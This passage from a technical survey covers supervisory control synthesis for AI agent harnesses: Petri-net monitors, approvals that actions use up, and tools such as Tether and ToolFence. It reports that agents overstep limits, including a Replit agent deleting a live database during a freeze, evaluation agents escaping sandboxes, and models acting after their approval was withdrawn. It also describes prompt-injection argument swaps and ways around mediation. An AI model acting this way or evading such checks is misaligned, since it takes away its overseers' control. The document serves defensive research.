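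The paper's example, a factory in which the supervisor sees repairs but not breakdowns, passes the check. Liu, Komenda and Li also give two conditions under which a template supervisor allows everything that a supervisor computed in the same way from the full plant would allow. One always holds if agents in the same group share no events. The other requires that if two sequences look alike, and each can be followed by an unobservable event with the same template name, then each of those events can follow both sequences.

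### Combining components in stages

Templates are no help if every agent is different. *Compositional synthesis* instead combines a few components at a time and simplifies each result before going on. Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, adapted an existing method of this kind to goals of the form "if these events keep happening, those events must keep happening too". Such a goal can require that every agent keeps getting turns. Each stage of their method works as follows:

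1. Combine some of the components, and keep only the part of the goal that concerns them.
2. Treat uncontrollable events shared with the other components as controllable for now, since those components may turn out to prevent them. Delete the states from which this part of the goal is out of reach.
3. Wherever the second step assumed that a shared event would not happen, add a transition for that event to a dead end, so that later stages have to avoid it.
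4. Merge states that differ only in events no other component uses, and put the smaller automaton back among the components.

When all the remaining components fit into one stage, the program solves the control problem for them with the full goal. The final controller consists of this solution and the partial controllers from earlier stages, running in parallel. The partial controllers only keep the plant away from hopeless states. They cannot enforce the goal itself, because a goal of this form has no maximally permissive controller. A controller may delay the required event for any finite time, and no finite automaton allows every finite delay while forbidding an infinite one.

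In the paper's small illustration, three components have more than 20 joint states, but the largest automaton the method has to solve has only five states. Gagliardi and his co-authors then ran larger tests on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The table gives results for five families of problems. Its last three columns describe the largest instance both methods solved.

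| Problem family | Instances | Solved all at once | Solved in stages | Joint states, at most | Largest automaton in stages | Time in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 81 | 50 | 71 | 2⁵⁰ | 6,560 states | 98 s |
| Robot search mission | 81 | 17 | 29 | 2²⁴ | 24,285 states | 230 s |
| Dining philosophers | 10 | 4 | 9 | 2²⁰ | 185 states | 1 s |
| Transfer line | 81 | 30 | 29 | 2²⁰ | 374,993 states | 231 s |
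| Air traffic (solvable cases) | 45 | 35 | 20 | 2³⁸ | 6,244 states | 110 s |

The staged method solved more instances in eight of the ten families tested, and in some it handled problems about a thousand times larger. Whenever the all-at-once method failed, it had run out of memory, and doubling the memory added less than 5% to the number of instances it solved. In one family, though, the staged method shrank the largest automaton by about 95% and still took longer, mostly because merging states is slow.

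The order in which the program combines components matters a great deal. It took the first two on its list each time. In the air traffic problems, these were monitors for different heights, which are largely unrelated, so combining them produced nearly every possible pair of states, and few could be merged. In the dining philosophers problem, where the philosophers sit in a ring and share forks with their neighbours, each new component made some fork events internal, which allowed the program to merge states. Gagliardi and his co-authors suspect that a better order would make the air traffic problems manageable, and their first trials support this.

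The deployment agents share no events with each other, so combining them first would be the worst order. Starting with an automaton for the one-slot rule and adding one agent at a time should work better, because each agent's events become internal as soon as it joins.

Sometimes parts of a system need no synthesis. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes a class of models for which a graph of dependencies between components shows where synthesis might still be necessary. Supervisors for those parts, together with the original specifications, are enough to make the whole system controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive. The paper identifies industrial systems that can be reduced in this way.

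Engineers can also split the specification. Komenda and Masopust do this by letting each supervisor observe additional events. Finding the smallest sufficient set of events is NP-hard, but according to *On a Distributed Computation of Supervisors in Modular Supervisory Control* (2016), a polynomial-time algorithm finds an acceptable one.

### Counting with a Petri net

An automaton needs a separate state for every situation, even when the rule depends only on a number. A *Petri net* stores the number directly. It has *places*, which hold *marks* (usually called tokens), and *transitions*, which stand for events. A transition can occur only if each of its input places holds enough marks. When it occurs, it removes marks from its input places and adds marks to its output places. The net's state, called its *marking*, is the number of marks in each place. The unlimited buffer from the first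 section, which no finite automaton can represent, needs only one place.

For the deployment service, give each agent i three places, Idleᵢ, Queuedᵢ and Runningᵢ, and put one mark in Idleᵢ at the start. So far this is the same plant as before, with 3ⁿ possible markings, but the net has only 3n places and 3n transitions. To supervise it, add one *monitor place*, Slot, with a single mark:

| Transition | Takes a mark from | Puts a mark in |
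|---|---|---|
| *callᵢ* | Idleᵢ and Slot | Queuedᵢ |
| *runᵢ* | Queuedᵢ | Runningᵢ |
| *doneᵢ* | Runningᵢ | Idleᵢ and Slot |

The proof that this works takes one equation. Writing each place's name for the number of marks in it,

Slot + Σᵢ (Queuedᵢ + Runningᵢ) = 1

This holds at the start, when Slot has the only mark in the sum. A call moves that mark from Slot to Queuedᵢ, a *run* event moves it to Runningᵢ, and a *done* event moves it back to Slot, so the sum never changes. No place can hold a negative number of marks, so at most one agent is ever Queued or Running. The net can therefore reach only 2n + 1 markings, and the proof doesn't require listing the others.

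The same method enforces any upper limit on the number of marks in a chosen set of places. The monitor place starts with as many marks as the limit still allows. A transition that adds marks to the set takes the same number from the monitor, and a transition that removes marks from the set returns them. With two deployment slots, Slot would start with two marks. Twenty agents could then reach 801 markings, but the supervisor would still only need to store one number.

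Controllability still applies, so a monitor place is valid only if it never has to block an uncontrollable event. Limiting Running alone to one mark, the most direct way to write the specification, would break this rule. The uncontrollable *run* transitions would take the monitor's mark, and the empty monitor would then have to block them. The designer instead has to limit Queued and Running together, so that only calls take the mark. The standard algorithm reached the same conclusion by deleting (Queued, Queued). In other systems, tightening a limit in this way may rule out safe behaviour.

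Monitor places can also block one another. In the earlier example with a deployment slot and a test database, each resource would get its own monitor place with one mark, and the agents could still deadlock. Both equations hold throughout the deadlock, so ruling it out requires further analysis of the net, which the number of joint states may again make impractical.

Gu and Zhu use a *coloured* Petri net for AI agents, in which a mark can carry data such as an agent's name. Marks can also represent human approvals. Each transition's label gives its action, who is responsible for it and whether it is controllable. A coloured net is shorthand for an equivalent ordinary net. It is much easier to write down, but the ordinary net still grows with the number of different values the marks can carry.

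### A hundred robots

Engineers can control a swarm of robots without modelling the whole group. Kaszubowski Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Supervisory Control Theory (pSCT) Applied to Swarm Robotics* (2017) with Kilobots, small robots that communicate by infrared light. The robots stood on a grid, and each had to choose one of four colours. No two neighbours could match, and the swarm had to use as few colours as possible. The best solution was a chequerboard of two colours.

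Every robot ran its own copy of the same supervisor. Choosing a colour, keeping it and starting a timer were controllable events, while messages from neighbours and the end of the timer were uncontrollable. An ordinary supervisor may allow several of these choices at once without specifying which to make. If the robot always makes the same one, it can loop forever without completing the task, even though the supervisor is nonblocking.

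Kaszubowski Lopes and his co-authors therefore gave each controllable event a probability weight. Colour 1 had a weight of 0.9, colour 2 had 0.09, and so on, so the robots preferred colours earlier in the list. If a neighbour had already announced a colour, another rule cut that colour's weight, by a factor of 10,000 for colour 1 and 10 for colour 4. A third rule made the robots wait for a four-second timer before each new choice.

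A single supervisor for all the rules would have needed 240 states and 2,480 transitions on every robot. With a separate supervisor for each rule, the total was 20 states and 220 transitions, which matters on a robot with so little memory. The robot combined the weights from the separate supervisors as it ran. The table shows average results for the first and last minute of the trials:

| Measure | 25 robots (12 trials of 25 minutes) | 100 robots (2 trials of 45 minutes) |
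|---|---|---|
| Links between robots of different colours | 68%, rising to 87% | 87%, rising to 95% |
| Robots within the two-colour limit | 52%, rising to 93% | 67%, rising to 87% |

The size of the supervisor depends on the number of colours, not the number of robots, so the same program could run on 25 robots or 100. Synthesis guarantees that each robot follows its own rules, such as waiting for the timer, but this guarantee does not extend to the group. The weights make clashes between neighbours unlikely but do not prevent them, and noise in the infrared signals sometimes created or broke links. In experiments, the swarm usually came close to a chequerboard, but two trials with 100 robots are too few to tell how the quality of the pattern changes with the size of the swarm. A few clashing colours do little harm, but this design would not suit the deployment slot, where a single collision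 breaks the rule.

### Agents that differ, join, leave or start others

A template method needs a group for each kind of agent, and the small plant grows exponentially with the number of groups. With twenty different agents, it would be as large as the original plant. Compositional synthesis doesn't require the agents to be alike. Neither does a monitor place, as long as each agent takes a mark when it calls and returns it when its job ends.

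An agent that joins in the Idle state behaves exactly like one that was there from the start but had not yet made a call. The template theorem and the equation for the monitor place hold for any number of agents, so the supervisors based on them don't have to change when such an agent joins. The staged method, however, computes its controllers for a fixed set of components, so adding an agent generally requires rerunning at least part of the computation.

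An agent can also leave safely while it is Idle, because it then resembles one that never calls again. If it leaves in the middle of a job, its *done* event may never arrive, in which case the template supervisor continues to treat the slot as taken and the monitor place never gets its mark back. The designer could add an uncontrollable *crash* event that frees the slot, but this works only if the harness can observe the crash and the job itself has stopped. A deployment service may well continue a job after the agent that requested it has gone.

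AI agents can also start further agents, which neither of the template papers models. A *start* event that belonged to both the parent and the child would break the rule that agents in a group share no events. A designer can avoid this by treating every possible child as present and Idle from the beginning. The model then includes everything the real agents can do, so the supervisor is still safe. But it may no longer be nonblocking, since finishing a task might depend on a child that never starts. Templates also cannot express rules about particular parents and children, such as a ban on a child using a tool that its parent may not use, because the specification must treat all members of a group alike.

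If identical agents share the places Idle, Queued and Running, a Petri net can represent the start of a new agent as a *start* transition that adds a mark to Idle. The transition does not change Slot, Queued or Running, so the equation for the one-slot rule still holds, even if agents keep starting others without limit and the net has infinitely many markings. If the harness can refuse *start* events, a second monitor place can also cap the number of agents. Each start takes a mark from this place, and each agent returns one when it shuts down.

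## Modelling language-model agents as a discrete-event plant

Every method described so far starts from a model of the plant. A machine's builder can usually supply one, because the machine has few states and somebody designed them. An AI agent with a command line and an internet connection comes with no such model, so an engineer has to decide which of its activities count as events, which events the harness can block, and how the harness will detect each event.

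### What becomes an event

Gu and Zhu leave out of the model everything that stays inside the agent, and sort the rest by whether the harness can refuse it:

| What happens | Place in the model |
|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool, sends a message or writes to memory | Controllable event |
| A tool returns its result, or a test passes or fails | Uncontrollable event |
| A human approves or rejects something | Uncontrollable event |
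| A message arrives, or an incident occurs | Uncontrollable event |
| The agent reasons, drafts text, retrieves a document or reads a refusal | No event |

Each use of a tool therefore produces two events, a call that the harness can refuse and a result that it cannot. The harness records that the result occurred, and the result's text goes into the language model's context window, where it may carry an attacker's instructions. The event model represents text only in condensed form, for example as the class of an email. Likewise, the event model can record a fact stored in the agent's memory, but not the stored text itself. Storing the text gives the harness no more reason to trust it when the agent recalls it later.

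Each event also has an owner. When an agent makes a proposal, the harness matches it only against the events that agent owns. An agent other than the reviewer cannot produce an approval by announcing "the reviewer has approved", because the approval event belongs to the reviewer.

Classifying an event as controllable means claiming that the harness can stop it. Gu and Zhu call a classification *honest* if it treats the completion of a software rollout as uncontrollable, since the deployment infrastructure finishes a rollout without further action by the agent. The *run* and *done* events of the deployment slot are uncontrollable for the same reason. If the engineer is unsure, "uncontrollable" is the safer label, because a supervisor that never relies on stopping an event stays safe even if the event turns out to be stoppable, though it may be stricter than necessary.

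The engineer must also decide when a task counts as completed. Gu and Zhu count a task as completed even if the agent stops without acting or hands it to a human. If only success counted, a nonblocking supervisor would have to keep success possible at all times, and it might disable the first step of any task that could fail permanently.

### Why the agent's reasoning can stay outside

The plant model contains every sequence of tool calls the agents could propose, sensible or not, so it can be used even though nobody can predict which call a language model will propose next. A particular agent, given its training and instructions, produces only some of those sequences. If the supervisor keeps every sequence in the plant within the legal language, it also keeps that agent's sequences within it. This still holds if the company replaces the language model with a newer one, or if an attacker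 takes control of it.

Only safety carries over this way. A release agent that never requests the security scan will never deploy, even if the closed loop is nonblocking.

The plant model must include the agent's tools, but not its thoughts. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks AI controllers by what they can change while running, from nothing, through their own parameters and choice of tools, to their workflows and goals. Eslami and Yu use differential equations and study stability, not event sequences, but the ranking is useful here too. The plant model remains valid when an agent revises its goals, because the agent still proposes sequences of the same events, but access to a new service adds events that the model lacks. Eslami and Yu treat the library of tools as fixed before deployment. Gu and Zhu's harness refuses any proposal that matches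 no event in the model, which has much the same effect as long as the agent cannot reach the new service by another route.

### Four assumptions

A supervisor that is safe on paper controls a model, while the harm would occur in a running system with files, credentials and customers. Gu and Zhu prove that safety transfers from one to the other under four assumptions. The table splits the last, complete mediation, into its two halves and gives their example of what can happen when only that assumption fails:

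| Assumption | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct initial state | The model starts in a state that describes the real system | The model starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Faithful steps | Each admitted action or outside event changes the real system as the model predicts | The interface mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging copy |
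| Forbidden states that cover the real harms | The real system is safe whenever the model is outside its forbidden states | The forbidden states omit a credential leak |
| Complete mediation of actions | The agent's consequential actions take effect only after the harness admits them | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line |
| Complete mediation of events | Every outside event is authenticated and reaches the harness, which updates the model | An incident freezes releases, but the harness never learns of it and admits one |

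The proof proceeds step by step, starting from a model that correctly describes the real system. Complete mediation ensures that every later step is an admitted action, a recorded outside event or an inconsequential internal step, and faithful steps ensure that the model still describes the system correctly after each one. The supervisor never lets the model enter a forbidden state, so the real system stays safe.

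Sandboxing and a trusted broker that holds the tools' credentials can together secure the first half of complete mediation. An agent without the deployment service's password cannot bypass the harness to deploy. But sandboxes do fail. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, OpenAI's evaluation agents left their test environments at least three times in three weeks in 2026, with safeguards deliberately lowered.

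A sandbox cannot secure the second half, because it concerns information from outside. Tool results return automatically to the harness that made the call, and engineers can make human decisions take effect only through the harness's authenticated interface. Incidents and completed rollouts are harder, because their source has to report them. If a report matches no event that is possible in the model's current state, the harness stops admitting actions and alerts a human. A late incident report does not trigger this alert, because an incident is still possible when the report arrives. Gu and Zhu therefore require these events to reach the harness before it admits the next action. For example, the harness could check whether releases are frozen before admitting a release.

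In the deployment example, recording *done1* late only keeps agent 2 waiting, but if the harness records it while the job is still running, it will admit *call2*, and the two releases can collide. Gu and Zhu therefore require the harness to record an outside event only after it has occurred. An admitted action must also take effect at the moment the harness records it, with no outside event in between.

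### One command, many actions

Gu and Zhu think the part most prone to error is the interface, which matches proposals to events. Matching is easy if the agent fills in a form with the name of a tool and a few arguments. But many agents type commands into a Linux shell, where a single line can start a script that reads a hundred files and contacts a server. The text of the command often doesn't reveal this, and running the command to find out may itself cause damage.

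*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system), while a local proxy holds outgoing network requests. From these records it infers a sequence of abstract actions of eleven kinds, including reading, copying, uploading and gaining administrator rights. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

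In one example given for Tether, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but only the first is acceptable. Tether attaches a sensitivity label to each file and passes that label on when data moves, so after the copy the report carries the inventory's label and Tether blocks the second upload.

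In supervisory control terms, the disposable layer makes more events controllable. The harness cannot prevent an ordinary script's individual file operations once the script has started, but under Tether it can undo them after the script finishes. The proxy, however, has to decide about network requests while the command is running, and nobody can recall a forwarded request.

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the data in the second came from the first. Tether assumes it did, which avoids missing data flows but causes some false alarms.

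Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Some runs contained only an ordinary task, while others added a hidden harmful one. The table covers the runs in which Tether could trace and model every action:

| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
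| LinuxArena (software engineering) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Both | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

For comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the commands, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When Sistla and colleagues also gave it Tether's policy, the figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. With or without the policy, it missed attacks hidden in scripts.

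Sistla and colleagues refined the policy over several rounds by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may make more errors on an unfamiliar workload than its perfect score suggests. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, such as changes to the list of user accounts during a software installation. Another seven came from contact with undeclared servers. In the remaining 17, a command such as a search through the whole disk had opened secret files, whether or not the agent used their contents. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% will produce about 47 false alarms for each real one.

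These figures also exclude much of what agents do. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs can only be assessed by examining content, for instance to spot a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether cannot follow what happens inside these, but it can detect and block attempts to use them. Blocking them restores mediation but forbids tools that many ordinary tasks need.

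Sistla and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean that Tether's policy upholds seven safety rules for abstract action sequences of any length. The proofs assume that Tether has inferred the right actions, which is Gu and Zhu's assumption of faithful steps. They could only test this inference, not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, carried them out by different technical means and checked whether Tether reached the expected decision. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks. The attacks' success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as they closed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names.

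### Where the plant is already known

The mapping problem nearly disappears in a factory. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 to assign tasks to robots that assemble printed parts. Each robot has a small automaton with states such as idle, picking, transporting and placing. GPT-5 reads the product requirements in ordinary English and writes a plan that specifies each robot's tasks and which tasks must come first. A program turns the plan into an automaton whose events are the start and completion of each task.

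The safety rules also begin as English sentences, such as a requirement that a pin must move before a gear does. A language model helps translate them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, and an expert checks the result. Another program then searches all joint states of the plan and the rule for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that breaks the rule to the language model, which may revise the plan up to five times.

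Lim and colleagues ran twenty trials in each of three scenarios:

| Robots, parts, rules | Rules satisfied by the language model alone | Rules satisfied with checking and repair | Joint states searched | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 170 | 0.1 s |
| 3, 4, 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 1,378 | 1.5 s |
| 4, 6, 4 | 50.0% | 86.3% | 14,618 | 25.5 s |

Violations remain because the language model has to interpret the feedback and does not always find a correct plan. The method verifies a finished plan rather than synthesizing a supervisor. A synthesized supervisor could use much the same automata to stop the gear from moving until the pin had moved, regardless of the plan. The number of joint states would limit both approaches.

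Even here, Lim and colleagues need assumptions like those of Gu and Zhu. The formal rules must express what people meant, and every event that matters for safety must be observable. They also assume that the robots can make the product. These assumptions are reasonable for an assembly station, where engineers chose the robots and can list their movements. But an agent with a shell can write and run a new program at any time, so its engineer must either list only broad kinds of action, as Tether does, or restrict the agent to a few well-defined tools.

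### Building a supervisor from records

Companies that lack a plant model may have extensive logs of what their agents did. The data-driven method of Liu and colleagues, with its robot that might drift off course, shows how far such logs can go. Let K be the set of observed completed sequences that the specification permits, and D⁻ a set of sequences known to be impossible. A nonblocking supervisor that achieves K on every plant consistent with the data exists if and only if, for every sequence s in pr(K) and every uncontrollable event u,

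su ∈ pr(K) ∪ D⁻

In ordinary controllability, the supervisor may ignore an uncontrollable event that the plant cannot produce after s. Here it may do so only if the event is known to be impossible after s. The condition is this strict because the supervisor must be safe for every plant consistent with the data, including one that can do everything not known to be impossible.

The deployment slot shows how much knowledge this takes. Suppose the log contains a single completed release, *call1, run1, done1*, and the engineer wants a supervisor that allows it. The sequence has four prefixes, including the empty one, and any of the four uncontrollable events might follow each prefix. Two of these 16 continuations belong to the release itself, and the engineer has to know that the other 14 are impossible. For example, the engineer has to know that agent 2's job cannot start before agent 2 has called.

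An engineer cannot prove from a log, however long, that an unrecorded event is impossible. More observations can make the condition harder to meet, because each additional permitted sequence has prefixes that must also be checked. If the engineer cannot rule out more events, Liu and colleagues recommend a smaller specification instead of more observations. For AI agents, engineers would have to establish what is impossible mainly from the design of the tools, such as a deployment service that provably starts no job without a request.

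### Errors in the model

A hand-written plant model can also be wrong. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) represent an error as a set of transitions that the real plant has but the model lacks. They then check whether the existing supervisor still keeps the plant safe once those transitions are added.

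One example is a machine that puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one. The supervisor lets the machine take a new part once the old one has left the buffer. If an attempt to unload the buffer fails, the supervisor still registers the unloading event and treats the buffer as empty. It then lets the machine take another part, and the buffer overflows.

In the deployment slot, a premature *done1* is an error of this kind. If the service can report either agent's job as done too early, the *done* reports are no more useful than the forged ones considered earlier, and the first caller again has to keep the slot. Other errors are harmless, such as when the service cancels a queued job and reports it as done, because the lock still opens at the right time.

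Even the small machine and buffer allow 2¹⁰¹ combinations of extra transitions, most of them physically absurd, so checking every conceivable error is infeasible. Shih and colleagues therefore use a language model to propose realistic deviations and a conventional program to check the supervisor against them. For the machine and buffer, GPT-5.2 proposed 18 deviations, and the supervisor could tolerate 15 of them together. In a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, they found that operators could safely press the confirmation key repeatedly but could not safely correct a wrong choice of beam, which was the fault behind real accidents.

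The result covers only the deviations on the list, and the lists differed greatly between models. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 proposed 16 deviations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 168, with just five in common. Shih and colleagues judged 60 of Claude's proposals realistic, so GPT-5.2 had missed at least 55. Longer lists take longer to check because the program tries every combination, and it had not finished with Claude's list after 24 hours.

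### Delays

The basic theory assumes that a refusal takes effect instantly. A harness that checks each tool call before executing it comes close to this, because the call has no effect until the harness allows it. The agent may have based the call on outdated information, since language models take time to generate text and tools take time to return results. This does no harm as long as the harness checks the call against the current state rather than the state when the agent began writing.

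An agent that is already acting may keep acting for a short time after it is ordered to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), one of these safeguards stops the model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of the order. An agent that makes one tool call per second could make 35 more calls in that time. Unless something else checks those calls, they are uncontrollable events, and the plant model has to allow for any sequence of them after the order.

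People or software must also notice that something is wrong before anyone gives the order. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity and would pause the activity if nobody could dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. The pause could therefore come up to an hour after detection.

A halt resembles the forced events described earlier, but it does not pre-empt other events. If halting were the only control over the two deployment agents, both calls would count as uncontrollable, and the standard algorithm would find no supervisor. A harness that checks every call can block new calls immediately, but it cannot stop a job already in the queue.

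## A synthesized supervisor between an agent and its tools

The execution harness that Gu and Zhu published in October 2026 uses classical synthesis to determine which tool calls an AI agent may make. It contains a coloured Petri net, whose marks record what has happened so far, and a supervisor that a program computes from the net in advance. Neither part depends on judging whether text looks malicious.

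### Four checks on one proposal

Suppose a release agent proposes to deploy a patch. The harness executes the call only if it passes four checks:

1. The proposal matches an action in the model. An interface looks for a controllable transition that has this action's name and belongs to this agent.
2. The arguments pass a validator, which applies rules that the net cannot express, such as a list of allowed servers.
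3. The net enables the transition, which means that every input place holds the marks the transition needs. A deployment needs an unspent approval, for instance.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current state.

Write u for the proposal, M for the net's current marking and t for the transition that the interface finds, with t = ⊥ if it finds none. Then

Admit(u) = 1 if and only if t ≠ ⊥, V(u, t, M) = 1, t ∈ En(M) and t ∈ S(M)

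where V is the validator, En(M) is the set of transitions the net enables and S(M) is the set the supervisor permits. If any check fails, the language model receives an error message and may try again, at the cost of another round of inference.

The third check depends on what has already happened, and the fourth depends on what could happen next. In the deployment slot example, if agent 2 makes a call while agent 1 is Queued, the check that fails depends on how the designer built the net. If the net includes the monitor place Slot, that place is empty, so the net does not enable *call2* and the third check fails. If the net describes only the two agents, it enables *call2*, and the supervisor has to refuse the call at the fourth check because (Queued, Queued) is one of the deleted states. Synthesis happens before the agent starts work, so at run time the fourth check only looks up the current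 state in a table.

Neither the wording of a proposal nor its purpose affects the third and fourth checks. An injected request that passes all four checks still goes ahead.

Much therefore depends on the validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyse. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that changes only a tool call's arguments. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company named in a bill, and injected text swaps in the attacker's account but leaves the tool and the amount unchanged. ToolFence also uses a coloured Petri net, but each mark carries the permitted recipient and amount, so the net blocks the altered payment. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark of mixed attacks, 5.1% of the attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 24.0% when the check on arguments was removed.

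### Approvals that an action uses up

Before agents, the same person usually approved an action and carried it out. As Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guarded Commits*, the person who approved a change on GitHub typically also held the credential for merging it. An agent may hold that credential while a human reviews the change elsewhere, so a mechanism is needed to carry the approval from the reviewer to the action.

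The simplest way to record an approval is an "approved" flag that the software sets after the review. But reading the flag doesn't clear it, so an agent can deploy more than once on the same approval (a *replay*).

In Gu and Zhu's net, the designer decides for each precondition whether an action *spends* it or only *tests* it. A tested condition still holds afterwards, because the transition returns the mark it took. "Releases are not frozen" is a condition of this kind. An approval is a mark that the action spends. Suppose only the reviewer's *approve* event adds marks to the place Approved, and only *execute* removes them. If the place starts with m₀ marks, then at any later time

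marks in Approved = m₀ + approvals − executions ≥ 0

Executions therefore never exceed approvals plus m₀. With m₀ = 0, each execution needs its own approval. This equation, like the one for the slot, follows from the structure of the net alone.

Budgets work the same way. A place that starts with 50 marks and loses one at every tool call limits the agent to 50 calls. The agent may be unable to finish within that limit, so a budget can make the closed loop blocking.

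Li and colleagues measured how much such limits add to other rules. They took tool calls that a language model had proposed in two benchmarks, and supplemented them with legitimate calls, calls at the wrong stage of the task and replays. Of the resulting 512 clear cases, 285 were unauthorized. The table shows how many of these their monitor let through as they added rules:

| Rules in force | Unauthorized calls admitted |
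|---|---|
| Only permitted tools | 89.1% |
| Arguments must also come from a permitted source | 81.1% |
| The call must also come at the right stage | 41.4% |
| The permission must also have a use left | 1.75% |

The monitor refused none of the 227 legitimate calls. We can't infer much about real attacks from the size of each drop, because it depends on how many replays and wrong-stage calls Li and colleagues included. But the last row shows that replays pass every other rule on the list. The 1.75% are five calls from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

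Single-use approvals do not prevent repeated actions if software can issue a new approval for the same action. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose user has confirmed one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the server only tracks which tokens it has seen, it issues a new one, and the money moves twice even though each token worked only once. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 10,152 tasks in which the outcome of an action was unclear, and the agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement.

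Their remedy is to keep a permanent record of each confirmation, tied to the action it covers, and to count every token against that record. They prove that

effects ≤ admissions ≤ permissions issued ≤ budget

The first inequality also depends on the remote service, which must recognize a repeated request and not carry it out again. Gu and Zhu's inequality counts *approve* events, so it similarly depends on the harness recording exactly one for each human decision, even if the message about that decision arrives twice.

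The opposite problem is a call that fails after using up its approval. ToolFence reserves one use of the approval before the call and deducts it once the service confirms success. If the service confirms that nothing happened, the use becomes available again. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until the outcome is known.

### Approvals tied to one artifact

A plain mark does not record what the reviewer approved, so an approval of one patch could be used to deploy another. Gu and Zhu colour each approval mark with a *digest* of the approved artifact, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents change. The *execute* transition accepts only a mark whose digest matches the artifact the agent is about to deploy. The inequality then holds for each artifact separately. In the equivalent ordinary net, each digest has its own approval place.

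Agent products have sometimes executed something other than what was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, covering flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product executed. For example, Cursor displayed a command without some of its arguments, and Claude Code installed the latest version of a plugin although the user had approved a specific earlier one. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

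A digest of the script would have caught the rewrite, as long as the harness computed it when running the script. It would not have caught the approved command that ran on a different machine, which is also on the list, so the colour has to include everything the approval depended on. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes a fuller record, with the type of decision, the approver's role, the artifact's version and digest, and the time. The type matters because a reviewer who confirms that a report's formulas are right has not agreed to send the report to anyone.

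Putting all of this on one mark also prevents a subtler mistake. Santos-Grueiro describes a ticket with two approvals, one that is still valid but was given for version 7, and one that was given for version 8, the current version, but has been withdrawn. A program that checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval of the current version finds both, although no valid approval covers version 8.

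Approval can be withdrawn during a task, which is another reason to check it just before the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions for it still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or a condition was altered without the agent being told. Four of the models each made the change without authority in 25 to 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not block. Notifying the agent helped the stronger models a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol then went ahead without authority once and the two Claude models never did, compared with 10 times for Gemma 4 and 15 for Qwen2.5.

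For the supervisor, a withdrawal is an uncontrollable event. When such an event can cancel a condition the agent relies on, a monitor place is no longer enough, and the designer needs full synthesis because the event may come at the worst possible moment.

### The release agent

Gu and Zhu's main example of such an event is a release freeze. Companies declare freezes to temporarily stop changes to their live systems, but an agent might not comply. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze.

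In the model, the release agent can run its tests and security scan in either order. Once a human reviewer has approved the patch, the agent starts a rollout in a scheduled change window. An incident can start a freeze at any time, and a *thaw* event ends it. Both events are uncontrollable. Starting a rollout uses up the approval and the change window, and the net allows this only when there is no freeze. A state is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. A task counts as completed if the release is live, if the patch failed its checks or its review, or if the agent aborted the rollout.

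Gu and Zhu ran the synthesis on five versions of this model:

| Version | Reachable states | Safe states | Safe and nonblocking | Reached under supervision | Can it deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rollout, freezes never end | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
| The same, with a way to abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| The same, with completion uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
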